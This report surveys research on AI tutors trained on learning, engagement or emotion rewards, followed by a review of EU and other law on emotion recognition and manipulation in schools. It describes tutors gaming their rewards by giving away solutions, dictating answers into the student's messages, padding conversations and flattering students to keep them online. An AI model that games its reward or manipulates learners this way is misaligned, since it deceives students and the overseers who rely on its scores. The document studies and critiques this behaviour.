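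| Design | What it makes harder | Who took part in the tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward success on a new problem | Pleasing the student or handing over the answer | A language model playing the student | Many test attempts after every lesson |
| Restrict the tutor's actions | Skipping ahead, or filling lessons with undemanding actions | Simulated learners | A map of the curriculum, and less choice for slower learners |
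| Count engagement only as the chance of continuing | Entertaining students who learn nothing | Simulated learners modelled on real logs | Large logs, and less effort for students likely to leave |
| Grade several teaching qualities | Raising one quality at the expense of the rest | Simulated students, with teachers comparing the transcripts | A judge model with errors of its own |
| Audit with delayed tests | Any rise in the score without lasting learning | Real students, but rarely with tutors trained on emotion | Class time and weeks of waiting |

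### Rewarding what the student can do afterwards

In the experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, the tutor learned to give away solutions because the simulated student could copy them from the conversation. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test to remove the benefit of copying. After the lesson, the student gets a different problem that needs the same method, such as 4(x − 5) = 8 after a lesson on 3(x − 2) = 12, and can look back at its own messages but not the tutor's. The student is a small language model that isn't told to act confused, so its mistakes are genuine.

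The student tries the new problem 16 times before the lesson and 16 times after it. The learning gain is the fraction that the AutoTutor researchers used for their human learners, with p as the share of attempts that succeed:

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

If the student does worse after the lesson, the gain is simply p after − p before.

The tutor receives this reward only if the conversation passes two checks by another language model. The conversation fails the correctness check if the tutor states something false or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected. It fails the second check if the tutor hands over the solution by giving the answer first, naming the method before the student has tried anything, or asking a question so leading that only arithmetic remains. If the conversation fails either check, the reward is −0.2, even if the gain was 0.5.

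The new test may make the second check unnecessary, since a copied answer no longer helps. To find out, Macina and colleagues trained their smallest tutor with parts of the method missing. The last column shows how a scoring program compared the tutor's replies with those of human teachers at the same point in recorded lessons.

| Version | Simulated learning gain | Handed over the solution | Reply rated above the teacher's |
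|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two checks | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the lesson's own problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The gains are practically the same, although one tutor gave away the solution twice as often as another. The new test removed the reward for giving away solutions but added no penalty for it. The similar gains also mean that the simulated student did about as well whether it had worked out the answer or copied it. The measure may therefore miss a difference in real students, who often remember less of what they were told. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

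Tutors also gamed the test during development. Some told the student the answer and asked it to repeat it, so the answer appeared in the student's messages, which the software did not hide. Others made empty remarks and were rewarded for what the student worked out alone. Macina and colleagues read conversations to look for such behaviour, and the final correctness check rejects dictated answers and lessons without any teaching.

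The full method improved the largest tutor's simulated gain from 0.22 to 0.29. That tutor gave away the solution in 9 per cent of conversations, the same as before training, while the smaller tutors still did so in 25 to 32 per cent. The largest tutor's requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9 to 22 per cent of its teaching moves, although the reward had no term for them. But it stopped asking students to work independently, because the benefit of independent work comes over several problems and each training lesson covered only one. It also offered encouragement in only about 2 per cent of its moves. The simulated student could not get discouraged and give up, as a real beginner might, so training did not reward the tutor for encouraging it more.

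The method takes a lot of computation even in simulation. A typical run involves 25,600 conversations, each with 16 test attempts and six votes by the judge model. It takes 10 to 12 hours on eight powerful processors, plus more machines to run the student and the judge. No school could test a child 16 times after each lesson, or remove the tutor's words from the child's memory. The closest trial with real learners used the storytelling robot, which had half of its reward based on learning. The trial scored what children said when they retold a story, which is easier to collect than a test.

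### Restricting what the tutor may do

A designer can also forbid some actions outright, however much reward they would earn. The tutor in *MC-CPO* is rewarded only for engagement, but it must follow a rule about prerequisites and keep three kinds of poor teaching below a limit.

The prerequisite rule masks a topic unless the student's mastery estimate is at least 0.7 for everything the topic depends on. Suppose equations with brackets depend on multiplication and negative numbers, and a student's estimates for these are 0.9 and 0.6. The software sets the probability of choosing equations with brackets to zero and divides the probability among the unmasked topics. When her estimate for negative numbers reaches 0.7, the software can choose that topic.

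The limits apply to three running costs. One grows when mastery hardly rises, another when the tutor's actions demand little thought, and the last when the student is engaged without gaining mastery. The designers first train a tutor with no limits and measure its costs. They then set each limit as a share of that figure, such as 90 per cent. Training maximizes

engagement − λ₁(cost₁ − limit₁) − λ₂(cost₂ − limit₂) − λ₃(cost₃ − limit₃)

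where each λ is the strength of a penalty. The software adjusts the penalties as training goes on:

new λ = λ + β(cost − limit), but never below 0

Suppose the unlimited tutor has a cost of 20, so the limit is 90 per cent of that, or 18, and the step size β is 0.1. While the cost is 19, λ rises by 0.1 at each update. If the cost falls to 17, λ falls by 0.1 at each update. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right weight for learning, as in the example of praise and the hard exercise. But the designer still has to choose the limits, and if the unlimited tutor is terrible, a limit of 90 per cent of its cost may allow terrible teaching.

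The mask alone would not prevent empty praise, which has no prerequisites. In one simulation with five topics, the tutor could always choose an action that brought the most engagement and taught nothing. An unrestricted tutor chose it 93 per cent of the time, while the restricted tutor chose it 30 per cent on average, with large differences between runs.

In a simpler simulation, the researchers trained one tutor without restrictions and blocked the useless action only afterwards. That tutor received almost no reward because it had never learned what to do instead. A tutor trained under the restrictions received 60 per cent of the maximum. A better filter could have substituted a useful action, but the result still supports imposing restrictions before training.

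The paper's main results are gains in mastery of 18.3 and 54.0 per cent on "real-world" data from two online learning platforms, Junyi Academy in Taiwan and a Chinese maths platform (the XES3G5M data set).

| Source of the topic map | Mastery gain, no limits | Mastery gain, MC-CPO | Increase | Runs that met all three limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junyi Academy | 0.729 | 0.862 | 18.3% | 0 of 10 |
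| XES3G5M | 0.796 | 1.226 | 54.0% | 2 of 10 |

No student on either platform used the tutor. The paper took a map of 14 topics from each platform's logs and simulated the learners. Even the maps may have had little effect on the results, since the unlimited tutor's engagement and all three of its costs for XES3G5M match those from the paper's purely artificial course of 15 topics to every published digit. The 54 per cent is therefore best read as another result about the simulation.

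The limits also worked less well than the gains suggest. On the Junyi map, the cost for undemanding actions did not change, and the cost for slow progress rose slightly, from 0.674 to 0.707. The tutor used for comparison apparently had to follow the prerequisite rule during testing as well, so the table provides little evidence about whether the rule itself helps.

The main drawback for learners is that they have fewer topics to choose from. This restriction lasts longer for slow learners, a fairness problem that the researchers raise themselves. The mask also depends on an accurate mastery estimate. A student who clicks through the hints and enters the answers could open topics she is not ready for, and one who makes careless slips could stay locked out of topics she would enjoy.

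### What the Junyi figure counts

*MC-CPO* also reports that 26.5 per cent of interactions at Junyi Academy were correct answers without a mastery upgrade, and presents this as evidence that engagement and learning diverge in real systems. The abstract mentions 16.2 million interactions, but the researchers analysed only 340,988 to get this figure, of which 90,485 were correct answers without an upgrade.

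Students there answered about 65 per cent of questions correctly, so roughly four in ten correct answers brought no upgrade. These include the first correct answers of ordinary practice and every correct answer from a student already at the top level. That share would rise if a tutor brought old topics back for spaced review, which helps people remember, and could fall if it rushed students from topic to topic.

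The 3.1 per cent for XES3G5M measures something different, because the researchers calculated mastery there from the answers themselves. They used a running average that gives each new answer a weight of 8 per cent, so a correct answer raises an estimate of 0.50 to 0.54. Since a correct answer almost always raises such an estimate, the rate was almost bound to be low. The researchers attribute the gap between the platforms to differences between their students, who answered correctly 65 per cent of the time at Junyi and 83 per cent on XES3G5M. But more correct answers would, if anything, create more chances for a correct answer to bring no upgrade.

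Both figures count students' answers, not a tutor's choices, so evidence of gaming would have to come from comparing two versions of a platform, one of them trained to raise engagement. Students assigned to that version would have to show more engagement but do no better on a later test.

### Engagement as the chance of continuing

Engagement has real value when students are free to leave, since nobody learns from a lesson they have quit. Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, give it that value and no other. Their tutor chooses the next word for someone learning English vocabulary. A standard reinforcement-learning method would value each choice as

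learning now + γ × learning expected later

with γ fixed at, say, 0.99. Zhai and colleagues replace γ with the estimated probability that this learner will continue after this particular word.

An example with invented figures shows how the best action changes. Suppose a student can expect to gain 10 more points of learning if she continues.

| Next action | Learning now | Chance that she continues | Value with γ = 0.99 | Value with her chance of continuing |
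|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | 1.0 | 0.90 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| Easier problem | 0.4 | 0.98 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| Joke | 0 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The fixed discount favours the hard problem because it doesn't account for the risk that she will leave. Using her own chance of continuing instead puts the easier problem slightly ahead. A tutor rewarded for engagement itself would choose the joke every time. When the reward is learning weighted by her chance of continuing, a tutor that told only jokes would earn nothing, because she would learn nothing by staying.

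The hard problem is worth more than the easier one when only 2 points remain to be learned (2.8 versus 2.36). It is also worth more in a compulsory lesson, where everyone stays.

The method has a drawback for students who are likely to leave whatever happens. If their chance of continuing is 0.50 after the hard problem and 0.54 after the easier one, the hard problem has a value of 6.0 and the easier one 5.8. The tutor would set the hard problem, making these students slightly more likely to quit. A public school would probably want the opposite policy.

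Zhai and colleagues built their simulated learners from 23 million study records of 33,700 people who used MaiMemo, a large Asian language app. They trained the tutor with one simulator and tested it with another, built from different people's records. In the test, 1,000 simulated learners had 28 days to study 1,000 words. With the new tutor, 31.1 per cent finished the course, compared with 11.2 per cent for the best existing method. Average scores on a simulated exam, including dropouts, were 55.9 and 22.4 per cent respectively. Restoring the fixed discount lowered performance more than removing either of the other two features tested.

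Their reward for learning includes the increase in a word's "half-life", the time before the learner has only an even chance of remembering it. For one simulated learner, a tutor without this part introduced more words in the first week (326 instead of 288) but produced a lower final score (51.8 instead of 63.2). Including the half-life rewards the tutor for some of what a delayed test measures, without waiting for the test.

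But the calculation assumes that the learner knows a word perfectly as soon as the tutor has shown it, so a tutor could earn reward by showing a forgotten word to someone who wasn't looking. The app's memory records come from learners' own ratings of whether they knew a word, and the simulated exam uses the same kind of estimate. The two simulators also share a design, so an error in that design would affect both training and testing. A trial with real learners would need to measure how many came back and how many words all learners, including dropouts, could recall.

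### Grading several qualities at once

Instead of scoring students' reactions, a designer can score the teaching. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained a maths tutor on eight qualities:

- accuracy
- not giving away the answer
- completing the lesson
- keeping explanations manageable
- asking good guiding questions
- prompting students to reflect
- adapting to the student
- emotional support

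A language model reads the whole conversation and the simulated student's profile, then grades each quality. If the tutor did not complete the lesson, every grade becomes zero.

The judge grades emotional support by the tutor's tone and by whether it treats mistakes as chances to learn. The student's feelings don't count toward the grade, so a tutor can't raise it by drawing polite smiles or driving away students who never smile. A tutor can still score well with stock encouragement that a real student would find irritating. The grade also barely separates competent tutors. An outside judge gave the original model 90.7 out of 100 for emotional support and PEARL 93.3.

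To combine the grades, the software compares eight conversations about the same problem. For each quality, it calculates how many standard deviations a conversation's grade is above or below the group's average, and then it averages these numbers across the qualities. This stops a quality with widely scattered grades from dominating the rest. The scaling of rewards gave encouragement a similar advantage in Olukola and Rahimi's simulation. But using standard deviations can also magnify trivial differences. The table shows an invented case with only two conversations and two qualities.

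| Conversation | Emotional support | Not giving away the answer | Sum of grades | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, but tells the answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Plainer, and guides the student | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

The conversation in which the tutor guides the student scores much higher when the grades are simply added. After the conversion, the two conversations tie, because a small advantage in warmth counts as much as a large advantage in not giving away the answer. PEARL also lacks the veto on serious mistakes that the medical tutor ClinTutor-R1 has, so high grades for manner can still make up for part of an error.

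Training also lengthened the average conversation from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds, while the judge's overall score rose from 81.5 to 88.6. A company that measured engagement by the number of messages would have considered this a success. A penalty for extra rounds, added with other changes, brought the average back to 6.9 rounds and raised the score to 92.9, so the long conversations had not been necessary for high scores.

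The judge used in training was too generous to the tutor it had trained.

| Tutor | Score from the training judge | Score from an outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 69.1 |
| PEARL | 92.9 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.8 | 85.7 |

Both judges rated PEARL much better than the original model. In blind comparisons of transcripts, teachers preferred PEARL in 64 per cent of cases and the original in 31 per cent. But only the training judge ranked PEARL above GPT-5.1. The teachers preferred GPT-5.1 in 52 per cent of comparisons and PEARL in 38 per cent. The outside judge was also not fully independent, because it came from the same family of Google models as the one that supplied the training judge's examples.

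The training judge agreed with teachers on 82 per cent of 300 pairs of conversations, but on only 69 per cent of the close pairs. Close pairs are probably common during training, because one tutor produces all eight conversations, so the judge may be least reliable on the comparisons that most affect the tutor.

A judge that reads transcripts can't determine whether a student will remember the method next week, or whether "oh, I see" was sincere. Its transcripts also include only the students that the simulator produces. PEARL's simulated students showed frustration or disengagement in 2.9 per cent of their turns, and those in two earlier simulators never did. A tutor trained on such students gets little practice with upset ones. Chang and colleagues did not test the tutor with real learners, and they leave long-term learning to later work.

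### Checking with measures that played no part in training

Every reward described so far is an estimate that a tutor might learn to exploit, so researchers have to check the result with a different measure. Macina and colleagues used one language model as the judge in training and another in testing, and they tested the finished tutor on a simulated student that was not used in training. For an emotion reward, the equivalent is a second measure of emotion that the tutor could not have learned to exploit.

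In the toy calculation with 20 remarks, the highest-scoring remark averaged about 2.6 on the detector used in training, of which 1.3 was error. A second detector with unrelated errors would give the same remark about 1.3, and the gap between the scores would reveal the error. If the detectors shared half the variance of their errors, the second would give it about 1.95, and the gap would reveal only half the error. Another camera program trained on the same observers' labels is therefore a weak check. Students' own reports, or observers who do not know which tutor a class is using, would be better.

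A full audit would randomly assign students to the new tutor or the old one and have everyone take a test without help some weeks later. Together, the results help locate the fault.

| Detector used in training | Separate measure of emotion | Delayed test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | No change | No change | The tutor has learned to move expressions or exploit detector errors |
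| Up | Up | No change or down | Students feel better but have not learned more |
| Up | Up | Up | The tutor is improving both |
| No change | No change | Up | The teaching has improved without changing the mood |

A school that looked only at emotion would drop the tutor in the last row, even though that tutor is worth keeping. The comparison group is essential because scores also rise when students get older or the teacher has a good term.

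The test has to include every student who started, or a tutor can look better because its unhappy students left. By the rule of thumb used for the million-student study, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 400 students in each group, and detecting 0.1 requires about 1,600. Assigning whole classes instead of individual students requires more students, because classmates tend to resemble each other. Such a test is far too slow for rewarding individual hints but manageable as a check before each major update.

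Many trials with real students have used delayed tests, such as the one by Oreopoulos and colleagues. Audits of tutors trained on emotion are much rarer. The trial of the storytelling robot came closest to such an audit, with comparison groups and a separate vocabulary test.

An audit is easier when the software keeps a record of its decisions. *IntelliCode* (David and Ghosh, 2025) describes a programming tutor in which only one component can change the learner's record, and each change is saved as a version that a person can inspect. The tutor detects signs of flagging motivation and responds with a limited number of supportive messages. Its reward excludes engagement and combines mastery gains with penalties for heavy use of hints and slow solutions. The penalty for slowness is questionable, since useful practice often slows students down. David and Ghosh tested the design on only ten simulated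 learners, so the paper shows how to keep such a record but not whether students benefit.

The simplest protection is to leave detected emotions out of the reward and send them to a teacher instead. The tutor is then not rewarded for changing a student's expression. But this demands the teacher's attention. In a class of 30, the boredom detector from the physics lab would set off about 2,000 alarms an hour, and only about 120 would be right. A usable display would have to show only long-lasting signs, or the average for each activity, where random errors matter less. Aslan and colleagues tried a live display with real students, but with only one teacher.

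Even an alarm can become a target if a school renews the tutoring company's contract only when the number of alarms falls. The company then has a reason to adjust the tutor until fewer students look bored, and easy problems and praise may do that faster than better teaching.

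## When is steering a learner's emotions wrong, and what does the law forbid?

Good teachers influence their students' feelings on purpose, so a tutoring system does nothing wrong merely by trying to cheer a student up. It does wrong when it influences her for somebody else's benefit in ways she can't notice or judge. European Union law bars schools from using software that infers emotions from students' faces, voices or movements, but it does not bar software that infers them from the content of what students type. Few rules anywhere limit what designers may train a tutoring system to maximize, and gaming the signal begins with that choice.

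### Encouragement, praise and guilt

A teacher whose class is losing heart may describe her own mistakes at school, or begin with a question that everyone can answer. She means to change how her students feel, and few parents would object. The line between this and manipulation has legal weight in the EU, because the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, bans harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) set out how the EU's executive reads that ban, and distinguish manipulation from persuasion by three tests:

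- Hidden influence: manipulation is mostly covert, and people might have decided differently if they had been fully aware of it.
- Bypassing reason: manipulation often exploits biases or psychological weaknesses. Persuasion may appeal to emotion too, but it gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge it.
- Self-interest: manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion serves both.

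The table applies these tests to three things a tutor might do for the student with the bracket problem.

| What the tutor does | Is the influence hidden? | Does it bypass her reason? | Whose interest does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages her after an error: "That's a common slip. The 3 multiplies the 2 as well." | No | No, it is true and tells her what to fix | Hers |
| Praises her because praise lengthens sessions | Yes, she takes it as an opinion of her work | Yes, it misleads her about her progress | The company's, if the extra time teaches her little |
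| Sends a reminder that a cartoon parrot cried because she didn't practise | Not from a teenager, perhaps from a small child | Yes, a parrot's tears are no reason to study algebra | Partly hers, if she wants to practise, and partly the company's |

"Good effort, keep going" is honest support if the tutor chose it to help a learner finish a problem, but the same words are manipulative if the aim was to keep her online. A parent who read the transcript couldn't tell the difference without knowing what the designers had rewarded the tutor for.

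One practical check is whether a remark would still work if the tutor explained the reason for it. "I'm telling you it's a common slip because people often give up here" does no damage, but "I'm praising you because praised students stay eight minutes longer" would ruin the praise. This check has a limit, because a teenager can see what the parrot's reminder is for and feel guilty anyway. The Commission accepts that people can recognize a manipulative technique and still be unable to resist it.

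The test of hidden influence is the hardest one for good teaching to pass. Bosch and colleagues recommended quietly giving a frustrated student an easier level, which is kind but covert. The experiments that deliberately confused people went further by telling them false things. The Commission discusses a comparable case, security training that sends people fake phishing messages without warning. It places this outside the ban because the deception is temporary, benefits the people it fools and causes no significant harm.

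The Commission also discusses a language course that uses subliminal techniques, which it does not consider manipulative if learners know about the techniques and freely agree to them. A tutor could likewise tell students at the start that it sometimes reorders problems or argues for a wrong answer, and then not announce it each time.

### Supporting feelings without watching them

The argument for emotional support from software is strongest for students who would otherwise get none. A student stuck on her homework at ten in the evening has no teacher to notice, and the AutoTutor trial suggested that a supportive tone can help beginners learn. Luján-Mora considers responding to students' emotions crucial to both their wellbeing and their results. He reports that participation rose by 15 per cent and average performance by 12 per cent with a detector built into Moodle, but those increases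 alone don't show that detecting emotions caused them.

However, a tutor can be kind without monitoring anyone. For example, it can tell every student who gets brackets wrong that the mistake is common. The case for monitoring therefore depends on how much an emotion detector adds to this ordinary kindness, and in the trials that tested this, it added little or nothing.

Monitoring has several drawbacks to weigh against that uncertain gain. Students keep some feelings to themselves for good reasons, and a girl who is miserable about something at home may not want her maths software to record it. A teacher who knows the girl may also notice, but can decide to leave her alone. Software can keep a record of every lesson, and its errors affect some groups of students more than others.

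Consent is a weak safeguard in schools because attendance is compulsory, the school marks the student's work, and a child whose parents refuse may have to sit apart from the class. Consent also may not cover everything the tutor does. A parent who agrees to a camera that detects confusion hasn't obviously agreed to a tutor that tries out remarks on her daughter to learn which ones make her smile.

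Monitoring can also pressure students to fake emotions. If a marker on the teacher's tablet turns yellow whenever a student looks bored, the student has a reason to look interested, and keeping up that expression takes attention away from the lesson. The burden would be greatest for students whose resting faces software tends to misread. Monitoring creates this pressure even if nobody intends it, but how often students would fake emotions in real lessons is an open question.

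### The European ban on emotion recognition in schools

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, both to companies that supply such systems and to schools that use them.

In the Act, lawmakers gave two main reasons for the ban. They doubted the science because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, a point the Commission supports with an article that draws on Barrett and colleagues' review. They were also concerned that the imbalance of power makes it hard for students and employees to refuse.

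"Education institutions" includes public and private institutions at every level, for students of any age, teaching online or in person.

| Use | Prohibited? |
|---|---|
| Inferring students' interest and attention | Yes |
| Detecting applicants' emotions during admission tests | Yes |
| Tracking where a student looks during an online exam | No, unless the system also detects emotions such as anxiety |
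| Noticing that students are talking to each other during an online lecture | No, unless the system also detects emotions |
| Emotion recognition in role-play for trainee actors or teachers | No, if the results cannot affect their assessment or certification |
| A language app with emotion recognition that someone uses privately | No |
| The same app when an education institution requires students to use it | Yes |

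European schools therefore cannot lawfully use much of the technology in this field. The ban covers a camera that reports bored students to their teacher as well as one whose output serves as a tutoring system's reward. It also covers detectors that process images on students' own devices, as Luján-Mora's system does to protect their privacy, because the ban applies to inferring emotions regardless of where the data goes. The Act excludes some research and development, so it would not necessarily have stopped every experiment.

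The Commission reads the word "emotion" broadly, though scholars may disagree about whether confusion is one. Its examples include boredom, interest and attention, but physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count. A student who slouches with her chin on her palm could be bored or tired, and software may lawfully conclude that she is tired but not that she is bored. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a legal analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out how fine this distinction is in practice. It also finds it unclear whether the ban covers products for which emotion detection is only a secondary feature.

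Software may also record that a student is smiling, provided it doesn't conclude that she is happy. Designers of a tutor that learns from rewards could give it a point for each smile, never label the smile as pleasure, and argue that the system infers no emotion. A regulator could answer that the designers reward smiles only because they take smiling as a sign of enjoyment. The Commission's guidelines don't discuss such a system, though they warn against relabelling emotions as attitudes to avoid the ban.

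### Medical and safety exceptions

The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a certified medical device, and safety means protecting life and health, not property. Any use must be strictly necessary, limited in time and scale, and no more intrusive than the alternatives. Schools may not reuse the data for other purposes.

Emotion recognition that assists students with autism can qualify for the exception, as can systems that improve access for blind or deaf students. A school can't use it to measure its students' general wellbeing, motivation or satisfaction with their learning. The Commission even excludes systems intended to detect depression or burnout in education institutions. A school that screened a thousand students for a fairly rare condition would face false alarms, with more serious consequences than an unnecessary hint. Some teachers may still find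 the exclusion hard to accept, since a correct warning about depression could matter far more than one about boredom.

### Words, keystrokes and clicks

The Commission limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Faces, voices, posture, heartbeats and the way a person types all qualify.

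If a student types "I'm hopeless at this", software may therefore infer discouragement from her words, because the Commission excludes the analysis of written text from the ban, but it may not do so from the rhythm of her keystrokes. A European school using MathBuddy, which combines typed messages with a camera, would have to switch off the camera.

The guidelines don't mention click logs, but they exclude inferences that use no biometric data, so a detector that uses only answers, hint requests and the order of problems is probably outside the ban. Pauses and response times are harder to classify. The Commission describes behavioural biometrics as distinctive features of people's movements and motor skills, but forty seconds spent on an equation reflects thinking more than movement. Mouse speed or the force of a click would come much closer to counting as biometric data.

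Even the treatment of cameras is less settled than the examples suggest. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that EU data protection law counts data as biometric only if it allows or confirms a person's unique identification, and that under a recital of the AI Act, the term should be interpreted in light of that law. An emotion detector can work without identifying anyone. If a court adopted this narrower definition, many detectors could fall outside the ban, which would defeat much of its purpose. The Commission prefers a broader definition, but its guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

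A tutor that falls outside the ban must still comply with data protection law, which covers students' messages and logs. Hungary's data protection authority applied that law in 2022 when it ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices, even though it didn't classify the recordings as biometric data. A tutor may also count as a high-risk system under the Act if it assesses students' learning and uses the result to steer their lessons. The Act permits high-risk systems but sets further requirements for them.

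### When does manipulation become illegal?

A text-based tutor that flatters students could still break the Act's separate bans on manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the practice distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

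The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they can game reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it cites the paper by Skalse and colleagues on reward hacking. This passage comes closest to describing a tutor that games the emotion signal. However, if the manipulative behaviour is only incidental, a company can stay outside the ban by taking appropriate steps to prevent and reduce likely harm.

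For children, the authorities don't have to show that a system impaired an informed decision, because children are less able to make one. The Commission gives the example of a game that tracks each child's behaviour and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. It lists lost sleep, trouble concentrating and poor academic performance among the possible harms. It distinguishes such designs from legitimate ones that engage users while respecting their autonomy and children's safety.

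Most gaming of the signal would probably fall below the threshold of significant harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that empty praise keeps a student online for an extra eight minutes on each of 190 school days. She loses about 25 hours over the year and gets no better at algebra. The Commission takes account of cumulative effects, the number of people affected and the particular vulnerability of children, so an authority could add up the loss across a million students. But the Commission is mainly concerned with physical, psychological and financial harm, and slow progress in algebra fits none of these well. The crying parrot is a more likely target if it makes young children anxious or unable to stop.

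### Amendments and enforcement

In July 2026 the European Union added AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material to its list of prohibited practices, but left the ban on emotion recognition in schools unchanged. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The same maximum fine applies to the older bans.

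The amendment also gave developers more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. A private language app that reads users' faces is in this category, and so are many systems for education. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new starting date for both as 2 December 2027.

Enforcement has been slow, and a European school that ignored the ban during its first eighteen months ran little risk of inspection. The Future of Privacy Forum dates the power to enforce the bans from August 2025, whereas a 2026 report by the European Commission dates the enforcement rules from August 2026. About a year after the guidelines appeared, no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice. In March 2026, the official list of national contact points for the Act covered only eight of the 27 member states (European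 Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Denmark's authority, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in September that it had finished its first inspections (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

### The United States, Britain and China

American law regulates this mainly through privacy rules. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data, including photographs and recordings, from children under 13. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before scanning anyone's face geometry. A company with the necessary consent may generally use the data to estimate feelings, but European schools can't permit this even if every parent agrees.

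School districts have lately gone further than these laws, though for different reasons. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) reports that the two largest US districts have imposed sweeping AI bans. New York City's one-year moratorium removes generative AI for about 600,000 children up to eighth grade and bans companion chatbots outright, according to *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (Stan, 2026). Up to 50,000 high-school students may still join pilot programmes. *The backlash against screens in schools is escalating* (Parshall) describes how some states are also limiting classroom technology more broadly.

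New York's moratorium would remove a chatbot tutor whether or not it detected emotions. It might not remove an older maths program that estimates boredom from clicks, because that program doesn't generate content. Stan contrasts bans like this with the AI Act, which regulates AI used on pupils but not AI used by them. An emotion-detecting tutor fits both descriptions, because it assesses the child using it.

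Britain has no direct equivalent of the EU ban. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 requires schools in England and Wales to get a parent's written consent before using biometric data to recognize a child, as fingerprint readers in canteens do, and lets the child refuse even if the parent agrees. A camera that estimates mood without identifying anyone may fall outside the Act, but a British school using one would still have to justify collecting the data under general data protection law. The UK's data protection regulator warned organizations in 2022 that emotion analysis was immature and risked discrimination.

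In China, companies are promoting emotional sensing as an advance in teaching. *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a report from July's World AI Conference by the business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), describes a learning agent called Aixue. Aixue uses the student's level of understanding, changes of mood and memory of earlier lessons to decide how to teach, and adjusts its wording and pace. It follows the student's state by analysing the sound and meaning of speech. Wang Lin, who leads the company's technical work, called sensing emotion an important part of understanding students.

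Yicai reports no results on learning, and its reporter found that noise in the conference hall made emotion recognition less stable and accurate. A European school could not use such an agent to infer mood from the sound of a student's voice, but it could probably use one to infer mood from a transcript. China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law instead treats biometric data and all personal data about children under 14 as sensitive, and requires a parent's consent for the children's data.

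### Rules about sensing and rules about rewards

Most of these laws regulate how a company obtains an emotion estimate, and few regulate how it uses one. The EU's ban treats a camera that helps a teacher notice a struggling child the same as one used to train a tutor to elicit smiles. A tutor rewarded only for session length, calculated from click logs, needs no emotion estimate and so falls entirely outside that ban. Consent laws have a similar gap, because parents agree to data collection but may never learn what the software is designed to increase.

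The bans on manipulation are a partial exception, since they cover a system's objective as well as its effects. A Chinese proposal of December 2025 came closer to regulating what a system is optimized for. It would bar companies that offer chatbots with human-like personalities from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Under that proposal, a company could still optimize a maths tutor to make students smile as much as possible, as long as they did not become addicted.

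Regulating the sensor is practical partly because an inspector can see a camera, whereas the reward is code that the company may change every week. A ban on cameras also protects children's privacy whatever the tutor does. But it may push companies towards text and click logs, from which a tutor can learn to please students just as well. The Commission advises companies whose systems use manipulative techniques to disclose the systems' capabilities and limitations, and it could ask them to disclose the reward too. Schools would then know what to test, such as whether a tutor rewarded for long sessions prolongs them unnecessarily.
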